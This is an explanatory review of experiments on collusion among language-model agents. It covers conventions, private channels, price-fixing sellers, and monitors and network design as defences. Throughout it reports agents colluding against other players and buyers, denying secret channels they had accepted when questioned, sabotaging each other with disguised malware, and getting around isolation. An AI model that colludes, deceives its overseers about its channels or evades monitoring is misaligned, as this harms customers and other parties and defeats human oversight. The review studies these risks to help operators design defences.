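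Separation works much better if the groups have different biases. Suppose the higher group drifts up by 0.02 per round and the lower one drifts down by 0.02. With no channel between them, they reach 1 and 0 after 15 rounds. With a channel at δ = 0.1, the gap shrinks by a fifth each round and then grows by 0.04, so it settles at 0.2, with the groups at 0.6 and 0.4. In this case the channel affects where each group ends up. An operator who wants separated agents to remain independent should therefore also run them on different models, which is close to Drexler's advice to make the systems diverse.

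Agents whose beliefs follow an averaging rule may also drift because of how they write and read messages. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tracked beliefs as numbers while language models put them into words for each other. GPT models made views in both directions more extreme, Llama shifted all views downwards, and Claude exaggerated negative views. In tests of four models under DeGroot's averaging rule, groups that should have settled at 0.50 ended at 0.44, 0.50, 0.01 and 0.15.

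### Conventions among language models

Language models have also played the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired 24 agents at random and had each pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds and were not told that they belonged to a group. With all four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group settled on one letter. With three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds.

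Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even when the models had no favourite at the start. A Llama 3.1 agent choosing between Q and M first picked each about half the time. After failing with M and then Q, it went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this one add up until the group nearly always picks M. Testing single agents without any history would not have revealed them.

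Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups of agents choose between two competing words more predictably. They simulated large groups from each model's measured responses. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents chose the favoured word in 63%, 72%, 98% and finally 100% of runs as the group grew. Two isolated groups would therefore choose the same word about 53% of the time at the 63% level, hardly more than by chance, and about 96% of the time at the 98% level. The size beyond which the same word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Isolating two large groups of the same model may therefore do nothing to make their conventions differ. Different models did sometimes favour different words. On one pair, Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her",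 while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the measured responses of the same four models to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agents with four partners each took up to 12 times as long to agree as agents in a fully mixed group, though the network's effect was inconsistent for Llama. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every network. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the other word won most runs on sparse networks.

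In another case, fewer links led agents to agree when free contact had prevented it. Llama agents never settled on either "young" or "old" in fully mixed groups of 1,000 or more, but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. They no longer agreed when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled partners before every exchange. In the combinations that always reached consensus, however, reshuffling usually sped it up, by 14% in the median case and 45% in the ten slowest. This adds to the doubts about Idowu and colleagues' advice to rotate partners, because rotation breaks up the local agreements that slow a group down.

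The simulated agents had up to 100,000 rounds to agree, compared with at most 40 for the people in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment.

Small groups of real agents can stay divided for longer. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave each of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents three partners and ran 432 games of 1,600 exchanges on eight networks. More competing letters stayed in use when networks were tightly clustered than when links were spread evenly, and longer memories had the same effect. Even so, partners in the clustered networks matched about 90% of the time. An operator could use clustering and long memories to prevent a group-wide convention, but partners would still coordinate most of the time.

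Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the agents' histories to other companies' models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94%. Choosing a letter from a short history is a simple task with an obvious strategy, so models may differ more on other tasks. Still, an operator can't assume that agents from different suppliers will behave differently.

### When the starting point still matters

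The direction of drift does not always decide the result. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents everyone else's current choice between two opinions and asked which they supported. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 100 pairs of opinions, and one formula described nearly all the answers:

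```
probability of choosing A = ½ · (1 + tanh(β · (m + h)))
```

Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, h is the model's bias towards A, and β is how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh gives an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

Suppose β = 2 and only 10% of a group supports A (m = −0.8). With a bias of 0.1 toward A, an agent that updates will choose A about 6% of the time, so support for A shrinks and the group stays with B despite the bias. With a bias of 0.3, the agent will choose A about 12% of the time, so support grows, and each gain makes the next more likely until A takes over. At this β, the bias must exceed about 0.27 for the group to switch to A.

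A starting majority can hold out against the bias on around 60% of the opinion pairs for both Gemini and Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% for GPT-5 mini. On such questions, two isolated groups that begin with opposite majorities can stay opposed for a very long time. De Marzo and colleagues also found that larger models tend to follow the majority more closely. If that holds, the starting majority may matter more in groups of advanced models than Dhayalkar's results for small ones suggest.

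*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) adds to the case for separation. In the study, 100 agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. In the main version, half began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. The study compared five networks, ranging from links only between the two camps to links only within them.

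Llama 3.2 3B agents moved quickly towards mild agreement when the camps were well connected. They moved more slowly when the camps had fewer links, and when the camps were fully separated, several opinions remained after 100 rounds. Gemma 3 4B agents barely changed their opinions on any network. But when Cau and colleagues told agents how their neighbours' opinions were distributed, Gemma agents in well-mixed networks also moved towards agreement, while those in fully separated camps kept the original split.

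The rules of the debate favoured this result, however. Each camp began unanimous, and the rules left two agents unchanged whenever they held exactly the same opinion, so a bias shared by all agents could not move a camp that was completely cut off. The slow change among separated Llama agents suggests that a few links between the camps remained. Dhayalkar's agents gave a new estimate after every message, even one that agreed with them, so they could drift without meeting any disagreement. Cau and colleagues also used only one topic and one network for each level of separation.

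### Stubborn agents

Someone who wants a group to settle on a particular position could add agents whose beliefs never change. In Dhayalkar's simulations, up to 10% of the agents held a belief of 0.95 throughout. They moved the group's final average by at most 0.15 but often prevented consensus. The share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen 3B, from 91% to 10% for Mistral and from 100% to 0% for Llama. It fell much less for Gemma 3 and Qwen 7B, whose groups tended to drift up towards the stubborn agents' belief anyway.

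Part of this drop may come from Dhayalkar's definition of consensus as a standard deviation below 0.12. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, a group in which the other 90% all agree on 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.195. It would not count as a consensus, even though someone worried about collusion would consider those 90% a very large cartel.

Stubborn agents did win groups over when the choice was between two separate options. Ashery and colleagues found that the minority needed to overturn an established letter ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents were removed. On a question where the model had a strong bias, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. An agent whose goal is to match its partners has a reason to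 switch once enough of them have, whereas Dhayalkar's agents responded to one estimate at a time and kept drifting in between.

The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on its members' positions in the network. In Passaro and colleagues' most uneven network, the typical minority needed was 3% if its members held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least connected ones. A coordinator that every message passes through is the best-connected agent, so an operator who uses one to limit contact has to guard it with particular care.

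### Larger models and other limits

Dhayalkar's method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies often do not fully provide for their largest systems. Tests of newer models have relied on simpler games. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) covers seven model families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. One experiment divided the agents equally among Claude Opus, the smaller Sonnet and the even smaller Haiku, and gave the agents on each model a shared starting label that had no meaning. The whole group most often adopted the label of the strongest model, Opus. In a marketplace where sellers bring different models, the most capable ones may therefore have the most influence over any convention that forms, even if they have no more links than the others.

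Most of the detailed measurements still come from small or older models, and they reduce an agent's view to one number or a choice from a short list. A real pricing agent would also weigh costs, demand and its instructions. The claims used in Dhayalkar's study were mostly factual, so a model's own knowledge could move it towards an answer, which may not happen with prices.

The agents also had no reason to collude, because none of them stood to gain from taking a position that harmed the people they worked for or from bypassing the network. Agents in the naming games earned points for matching, but their agreement harmed nobody, and Dhayalkar's agents were only asked for a well-judged estimate.

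## Experiments that add, remove or reshape channels

Other researchers have given agents something to gain at others' expense, varied the channels between them and measured who came out ahead.

### A private channel between two teammates

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate. In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer, and the team must divide up tickets, which are small pieces of work on a codebase. In another, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies, and in the third, assistants arrange meetings. The agents first talk for several rounds on a channel that everyone can read, and then each makes its own choice.

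In the ticket task, each agent knows its own engineer's skills and free hours but not the other engineers', and it can claim at most one ticket. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and falls with the effort they take and whenever two agents claim the same ticket.

Because every outcome has an exact score, Nakamura and colleagues could measure collusion by what agents did as well as by what they wrote. They used regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice:

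```
regret of agent i   = (best reward i could get, given the others' choices)
                      − (reward i actually got)

coalition advantage = (average regret of the other agents)
                      − (average regret of the pair)
```

Suppose four agents have claimed their tickets. Agent 1 earned 9 but could have earned 10 with a different ticket, so its regret is 1. Agent 2 could not have done better, so its regret is 0. Agents 3 and 4 have regrets of 3 and 4. If agents 1 and 2 are the pair suspected of colluding, their average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 3.5, which gives the pair an advantage of 3. Nakamura and colleagues also measured overall regret, which is how far the team's total fell short of the best possible total, because a pair's advantage does not prove that the team suffered.

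Their main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one. The pair kept its ordinary instructions and received no hint that it should work against the others. Each of 19 models was tested in the same ten set-ups with and without the private channel. Another model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, counting every increase, however small. If the channel had no effect, 11 or more models would still show an increase about a third of the time. The judge's rating rose by a full point or more in only 2 models.

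The significance tests in the appendix show the same pattern. Across all the models, the judge's rating rose by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), so the change in talk is real. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19), which is compatible with no change or a small loss. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe their finding mainly as attempted collusion, visible in conversation but not reliably in actions.

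Even the change in the agents' messages may be fairly innocent. On one of the judge's three scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and the description of a 4 includes secrecy as a sign of collusion. Two honest agents that agree in private on who takes which ticket might score higher on this scale than two that do so in public. In one exchange from the experiment, an agent claims a ticket, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which is what the team needs.

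One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show an effect in its actions. When Nakamura and colleagues increased its set-ups from 10 to 50, the channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They picked this model because its first result was high, and the 50 set-ups appear to include the original 10, so the true effect is probably smaller. Larger models tended to gain less advantage from the channel than smaller ones.

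Instructions mattered more than the channel. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's rating also rose by at least a point in 15. But the main comparison did not include a pair with the same instructions and only the public channel. Operators most need to know about that case because it would show how much a private channel adds for agents that already intend to collude.

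The results also can't be attributed to secrecy alone, because the private channel gave the pair more room to talk. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Extra messages would help even honest agents avoid claiming the same ticket. A cleaner test would give two agents the same number of extra messages on a channel that everyone can read.

Exposing side deals made on the private channel worked well, even though the channel stayed open. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude, the pair's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 when a monitor read the private messages and reported any side deals on the public channel. The interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so its size is uncertain. An operator can use this method only on channels it knows about.

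### Six communication graphs

Nakamura and colleagues also changed the shape of the public network, comparing a fully linked group, a line, a star and three kinds of random network. In the meeting task, some agents had instructions to spread a false claim, for example that a particular colleague was away all week. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

When all the liars repeated the same claim about the same colleague, belief in it on most networks rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. The lies affected the meetings less than they affected beliefs. Having each liar make a claim about a different colleague disrupted the schedule more, but belief in those claims often stayed low in the fully linked and star networks.

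In both of those networks, any two agents are at most two steps apart, so an honest agent can check a claim with someone nearby. Suppose agent 1 falsely announces that agent 5 is away. In a fully linked group, agent 5 can correct this for everyone at once. In a line of five agents, agent 2 hears the lie directly from agent 1, while the correction has to pass through agents 4 and 3. If agent 3 is also lying, the correction may never reach agent 2.

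Nakamura and colleagues advise operators to keep paths open so that agents can cross-check each other. A link can spread a harmful position, but it can also carry the message that exposes a lie, so an operator who removes links to stop colluders may cut off the agents that would have caught them. The fully linked group was also less affected than the other networks when two agents with ordinary instructions received a private channel.

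No network layout consistently hindered colluders. Three models played the ticket task on a star, a fully linked group and a random network, with two agents instructed to collude. Without any special tactics, the colluders had the highest regret on the star and the lowest on the random network in all three models. But when GPT-4o mini colluders claimed to be in charge, the order reversed, with regret of 3.1 on the star, 6.4 in the fully linked group and 9.4 on the random network. Each figure is an average over only five set-ups, and individual results varied widely.

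Letting agents look up the facts is a more direct remedy for false claims. When every agent could see a record of the colleague's true availability, acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 out of 40 cases to none, although the liars sent about as many messages as before. In the marketplace, a shared record of stock and deliveries could likewise help sellers avoid accepting each other's false claims.

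### Sellers that can send messages

Price-fixing puts the interests of agents and outsiders in direct conflict. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded lots of metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In each round, sellers named their asking prices and buyers named their bids. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

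In half of the sessions for the main comparison, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest using it to fix prices. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, and there were ten sessions with messages and ten without. Agrawal and colleagues then added two kinds of pressure to sessions with messages:

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
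|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | 86.18–89.69 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | 88.06–92.87 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | 85.15–87.30 | $365 |
| Messages and a demanding boss | $96.26 | 95.84–96.60 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and demanding boss | $96.16 | 95.65–96.55 | $450 |

Messages clearly changed what the sellers tried to do. When they could message each other, their private reasoning contained more plans to coordinate, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and moved closer together over time. Without messages, sellers still showed some signs of wanting to cooperate, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked for more than the competitive price.

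The effect on actual trades is less certain. Buyers paid $2.81 more per lot when sellers could talk, but the two intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them puts the difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Sellers earned less in total when they could talk, even though their margin was about $10.50 per lot instead of $7.70, which implies that they sold only a little over half as many lots. Buyers lost the most from the missed trades, because each lot was worth more to them than its price.

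The sellers knew that the overseer read their messages. If it found strong evidence of collusion, it limited every seller to five characters per message for the rest of the session. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate, with messages such as "wait" or a single arrow pointing down, but prices became less aligned and the average trade price fell by more than $4. That fall combines the effects of the shorter messages, the surveillance and a warning that colluders would lose their licences, so it does not show the effect of limiting messages alone.

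The same measures had almost no effect when the company's chief executive threatened, in a message, to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins. Trades averaged about $96 with or without the overseer. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the sellers may have refused to lower their prices without colluding. In that case, prices would have stayed high even with the channel closed. In this experiment, the sellers' instructions affected prices more than the channel did, and a marketplace operator controls the channel but usually not those instructions.

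### Agents that choose to open a channel

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let the agents decide whether to talk privately, whereas researchers made that choice in the experiments described so far. In four-player games, they offered one agent a secret channel to a partner of its choice. The channel opened only if the partner agreed, and either agent could refuse without penalty. The standard offer explicitly described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players.

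The researchers made 500 of these offers to each of the four smallest models and 100 to each of the others. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of them, while Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Qwen accepted 58% of the time and Claude 100%.

The wording also affected three of four newer models, each given 50 offers per wording. All four accepted every neutral offer. When the offer was openly described as unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6%, GPT-5.5 accepted 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted none and Claude Opus 5 accepted all. Sonnet 5 also refused the neutral offer if the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that could not see its decision. A model that refuses a channel in a safety test may therefore accept the same channel in normal use, where nobody calls it unfair.

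Refusals still protected other players in mixed groups. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a channel, but only 30% of these offers led to a working channel, because it mostly invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always declined. This supports Drexler's advice to make systems diverse, at least when some of them refuse.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the channel's effect by having four small models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, play each other. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge moves closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also zap a neighbour, freezing that player for five steps.

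The researchers ran three sequences of games for each condition, with 50 games per sequence in Liar's Bar and 20 in Cleanup. The pair received its advantage partway through. In a separate condition, the pair received no channel but a secret hint, which in Liar's Bar told both agents to leave each other's claims unchallenged and go after the other players. The average scores per game changed as follows:

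| Game and advantage | Colluding pair, before → after | Other two players, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, secret channel | 10.3 → 31.8 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Liar's Bar, secret hint | 11.9 → 21.9 | 2.4 → 3.1 |
| Cleanup, secret channel | 6.8 → 5.9 | 5.5 → 0.3 |
| Cleanup, secret hint | 6.4 → 6.6 | 6.2 → 0.1 |

In sequences without either advantage, scores hardly changed at the same points. Successive games are not independent because they share a history, so Zeng and Rudzicz call their significance tests exploratory. However, the largest changes are too big to depend on the choice of test.

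In Liar's Bar, about 80% of the pair's messages revealed the sender's cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner. The pair's challenge rate fell from 98% before the channel opened to 31% afterwards. Its score tripled, while the other two players' low scores stayed about the same.

In Cleanup, the channel badly hurt the other players without raising the pair's scores. The pair zapped as often as before, but the messages probably helped both agents aim at the same victims and avoid hitting each other. The victims had spent 31% of their actions cleaning the river, compared with 3% for the colluders. Once the victims almost stopped acting, hardly anyone cleaned, which may be why the colluders' scores fell slightly. A detector that looks only for unusual gains would have missed the collusion.

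The hint produced about half as much gain as the channel in Liar's Bar and did as much damage as the channel in Cleanup, even though the two agents could not message each other. They only needed to know who their partner was and to share a plan. Closing every channel between two sales agents may therefore achieve little if the businesses using them buy the agents' instructions from the same supplier.

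These games also don't measure the effect of a channel alone, because the offer described it as a means of coordinating against other players. The models that played were far weaker than current ones. These experiments didn't test what the newer models would do with a channel after accepting it, but Zeng and Rudzicz did test whether models would admit to having one. They asked models about a secret channel or hint the models had accepted, 456 times under various conditions. The models denied it 72 times, almost always when the questioner could see only the answer and not the record. Operators therefore can't rely on asking agents which channels exist and need logs of them.

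### A pricing game with and without a back-channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test closer to the marketplace. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers favour the cheapest. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Competition in such a game normally pushes prices down towards cost.

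Given a private back-channel, the agents began to collude in the first round, when one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct channels, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed the prices.

This is the most direct test of the operator's question, and the result is discouraging. But Anthropic did not publish which models played, how many games they played or what prices they charged. The missing prices matter most, because identical prices alone do not prove collusion. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same if they competed as hard as possible, and agents that run on the same model often make the same choice independently. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same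 name for a code branch. Without price levels, readers cannot tell how much of its margin the cartel kept after it lost the back-channel.

A channel does not guarantee successful collusion either. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the others. The agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, so they lost much of their reward.

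### The cost to honest work

An operator has to weigh any protection against what the agents could have achieved by talking. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how communication affected performance on six kinds of work, including financial analysis, web research and software engineering. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: isolated agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that talk directly to each other, and a mixture of the last two. The 260 configurations used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all had the same tools and computing budget.

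By their measure, teams of isolated agents amplified individual agents' errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. An isolated agent's mistake can go straight into the final result, whereas a coordinator can catch it first. The best arrangement depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web research, agents that talked directly to each other did 9.2% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, and isolated agents did worst.

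A coordinator limits direct contact between agents and catches many errors, which makes it look like a good compromise, but it also gives one agent a lot of power. In Nakamura and colleagues' hospital task, colluders reached their goals more reliably when they included the agent that controlled the shared supplies.

Moderate cuts can improve results. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that removes links and agents from a team with its performance in mind. Cutting 25% of the links and 20% of the agents raised average accuracy on six tests from 89.63% to 90.71%, and the models processed about a quarter less text. Cutting 40% of the agents instead lowered accuracy to 88.71%, mostly because results on a coding test fell by 6.5 points. Coding may depend on communication between agents with different roles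 in writing and checking code. These gains may not carry over to cuts meant to prevent collusion, because an operator worried about collusion would choose different links, perhaps including the most useful ones.

Anthropic compared connected and isolated agents in a search for security flaws in 15 software projects. A team of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws. Isolated agents found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computation and searched only the code that researchers had assigned to them. Within that code, the two approaches were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each approach found many that the other missed. For this kind of work, isolation reduces efficiency only slightly, though the connected agents also built tools and learned to specialise.

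Isolation does much more harm when agents share a resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Agents in separate sandboxes can still interfere with each other if the sandboxes share servers, a budget or stock.

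In another test, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without knowing about the others. They sabotaged each other's work, in some cases with disguised malware. Many groups eventually agreed to a truce by leaving notes in shared files or in the descriptions of their code changes, which made the shared codebase an unplanned channel. With the Mythos 5 model, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. A permitted channel might have prevented much of the fighting.

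### Whom closing a channel protects

The benefit of closing a channel depends on what the colluders use it for. In Liar's Bar, each player's cards were hidden, and a partner could learn them only through a message. A pair without a channel or a shared hint had no comparable way to protect each other's bluffs. In the pricing game, each agent could already see its rivals' prices on the public board, and sellers in the marketplace should be able to see each other's prices too. Blocking messages could stop sellers from secretly sharing their costs or dividing up customers, but it may do little for shoppers if sellers can follow each other's listed prices. The main doubt is how high such prices go. Researchers have studied this more carefully with pricing agents that never had a channel, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

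A company that runs a cooperative team has less reason to close private channels as a precaution. Among agents with ordinary instructions, a private channel led to more suspicious talk but gave the pair using it no reliable advantage, and a graph with fewer links can make lies and mistakes harder to catch. Monitoring the channel removed most of the colluders' advantage while keeping the channel useful. The case for closing it is stronger if the company has reason to think that some agents already have a harmful aim, though none of these studies isolated how much closing it would help.

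Most of the experiments also compare agents that had a channel with agents that never did. But an operator who closes a channel after discovering a cartel is dealing with agents that may remember what they agreed. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion between language models can continue after the reward that caused it is removed and after a partner is replaced. The overseer in the double auction restricted messages after collusion had begun, but it also threatened the sellers. In all of these tests, the researchers could be fairly sure that a closed channel stayed closed, whereas agents in a July 2026 incident found a way around their isolation.

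## Experiments on collusion without messages

Even if a marketplace perfectly enforced a ban on messages, its sales agents could collude tacitly by watching and responding to each other's prices.

### A price war between two sellers

Two sales agents sell the same product and set a new price every week. Each week, 300 shoppers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller if its price is at most $100 above cost. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the shoppers evenly. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, ran a laboratory market with essentially these rules.

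If both agents charge $100 above cost, each earns 150 × $100 = $15,000 a week. If agent 1 cut its price to $99 above cost, it would win every shopper and earn 300 × $99 = $29,700, a one-off gain of $14,700. Agent 2 would see this and cut its own price in response. In the harshest kind of price war, both sell at cost from then on and earn nothing.

Whether the price cut is profitable depends on how patient the agent is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the value to the agent today of a dollar of next week's profit. If δ = 0.9, a dollar next week is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the week after is worth 81 cents.

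```
keep the high price:  15,000 + 15,000·δ + 15,000·δ² + …  =  15,000 / (1 − δ)
undercut once:        29,700 + 0 + 0 + …

the high price is stable if 15,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 29,700, that is, if δ ≥ 0.495
```

An agent that values next week's profit at half of this week's or more therefore does better by leaving its price alone. The same reasoning gives the condition for other markets:

```
δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit at the high price)
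    / (profit from undercutting − profit in the price war)
```

With n sellers in the market above, this is about (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 for four sellers and 0.875 for eight. It rises with n because each extra seller reduces everyone's share of the high-price profit, while a seller who undercuts the others still wins the whole market.

Few AI agents are likely to be too impatient to sustain a high price. If a business discounts profits by 10% a year and its agent changes prices daily, δ is about 0.9997 per day, which satisfies the condition for more than 3,000 sellers. But the condition only covers whether a high price would last once every seller charges it. Sellers still have to reach that price, and the first to raise its own loses customers until the others follow.

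Messages can help with that step, but they don't change the condition, because sellers can't sue each other for breaking a promise to fix prices. Fonseca and Normann point out that economic theory therefore often predicts the same stable outcomes with or without talk, although the law treats the two cases very differently.

### What talk adds among people

In Fonseca and Normann's main experiment, 120 students played as sellers in groups of two, four, six or eight. They set prices for 29 rounds without any contact, then for 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each.

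| Sellers in the group | Average selling price without talk (maximum 100) | Average selling price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 groups once the students could talk, and they rose most in groups of four. Pairs had less to gain, since they already reached half the maximum price without talking. Groups of eight had trouble keeping to an agreement even when they could discuss it. With only six groups of each size, the peak at four is uncertain.

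Among human sellers, then, a ban on communication nearly restores competition in groups of four or more but has much less effect on pairs. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) made a similar comparison in markets where firms choose how much to produce, and pairs again found it easier to collude tacitly. The paper argues that two firms may not bother to form a cartel because their profits are already high without one. Two sellers in a marketplace may therefore still be colluding even if it finds no messages between them.

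The effect of communication on prices also depends on what is said. Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, found in a cartel experiment that communication raised prices only if it was very explicit about the cartel's plan. The effect disappeared when someone openly distanced themselves from the plan. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that prices rose only slightly with "hard" information (facts that others can verify) but substantially with "soft" information, such as statements of intent.

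Both results support the fixed forms that Reid and colleagues recommend, but Idowu and colleagues note that language models can hide signals even in permitted messages.

### Programs that never had a channel

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied pricing programs that could not communicate and had no instructions to collude. The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices that all sellers had charged in the previous round. A program first chose prices at random, then relied increasingly on its table, which it updated after every round.

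Two programs ended up with 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn compared with competing firms. Three programs got 64% and four got 56%.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to the old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, learned to charge close to the competitive price.

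This price war is milder than the endless one in the two-seller example. Programs that experiment with prices would eventually start an endless war by accident.

Q-learning is slow, which limits the practical danger. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if prices changed hourly.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two of them plain instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales, but nothing suggested that it should cooperate or that its rival was also software. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the result held when the researchers repeated the test with the much newer GPT-5.2.

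Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. Agents whose instructions repeated the focus on long-run profit earned almost as much as a monopoly would. Agents told instead that a lower price could increase sales charged less, though still more than competing firms would.

Reasoning about price wars contributed to the agents' high prices. Fish and colleagues reset some markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The agent then set a substantially higher price.

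Agents can also divide up a market without talking. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms decided how much of each of two products to make in each of 50 rounds. Each firm could make one product at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of the product it made more cheaply, and buyers' gains from trade fell to about 73% of the competitive level.

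Some of this specialisation is efficient, because each firm makes what it can produce more cheaply. But agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, so specialising saved almost nothing. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested could divide markets, though only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

Agents never returned to a market they had left, even though returning would have paid at first. Under the study's demand formula, a firm with one product to itself can earn 1,800 per round. Selling some of its rival's product as well would add 200 per round until the rival retaliated, after which each firm would earn about 1,444. The stability condition then requires a δ of only (2,000 − 1,800) / (2,000 − 1,444) = 0.36, so even fairly impatient firms would stay out of each other's markets.

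### More sellers and more varied sellers

A marketplace that can't stop tacit collusion by closing channels may still be able to change who takes part. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of sellers and the differences between them. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and, unless stated otherwise, were told to use a δ of 0.95. Each run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

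| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price for that many sellers | Rise above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
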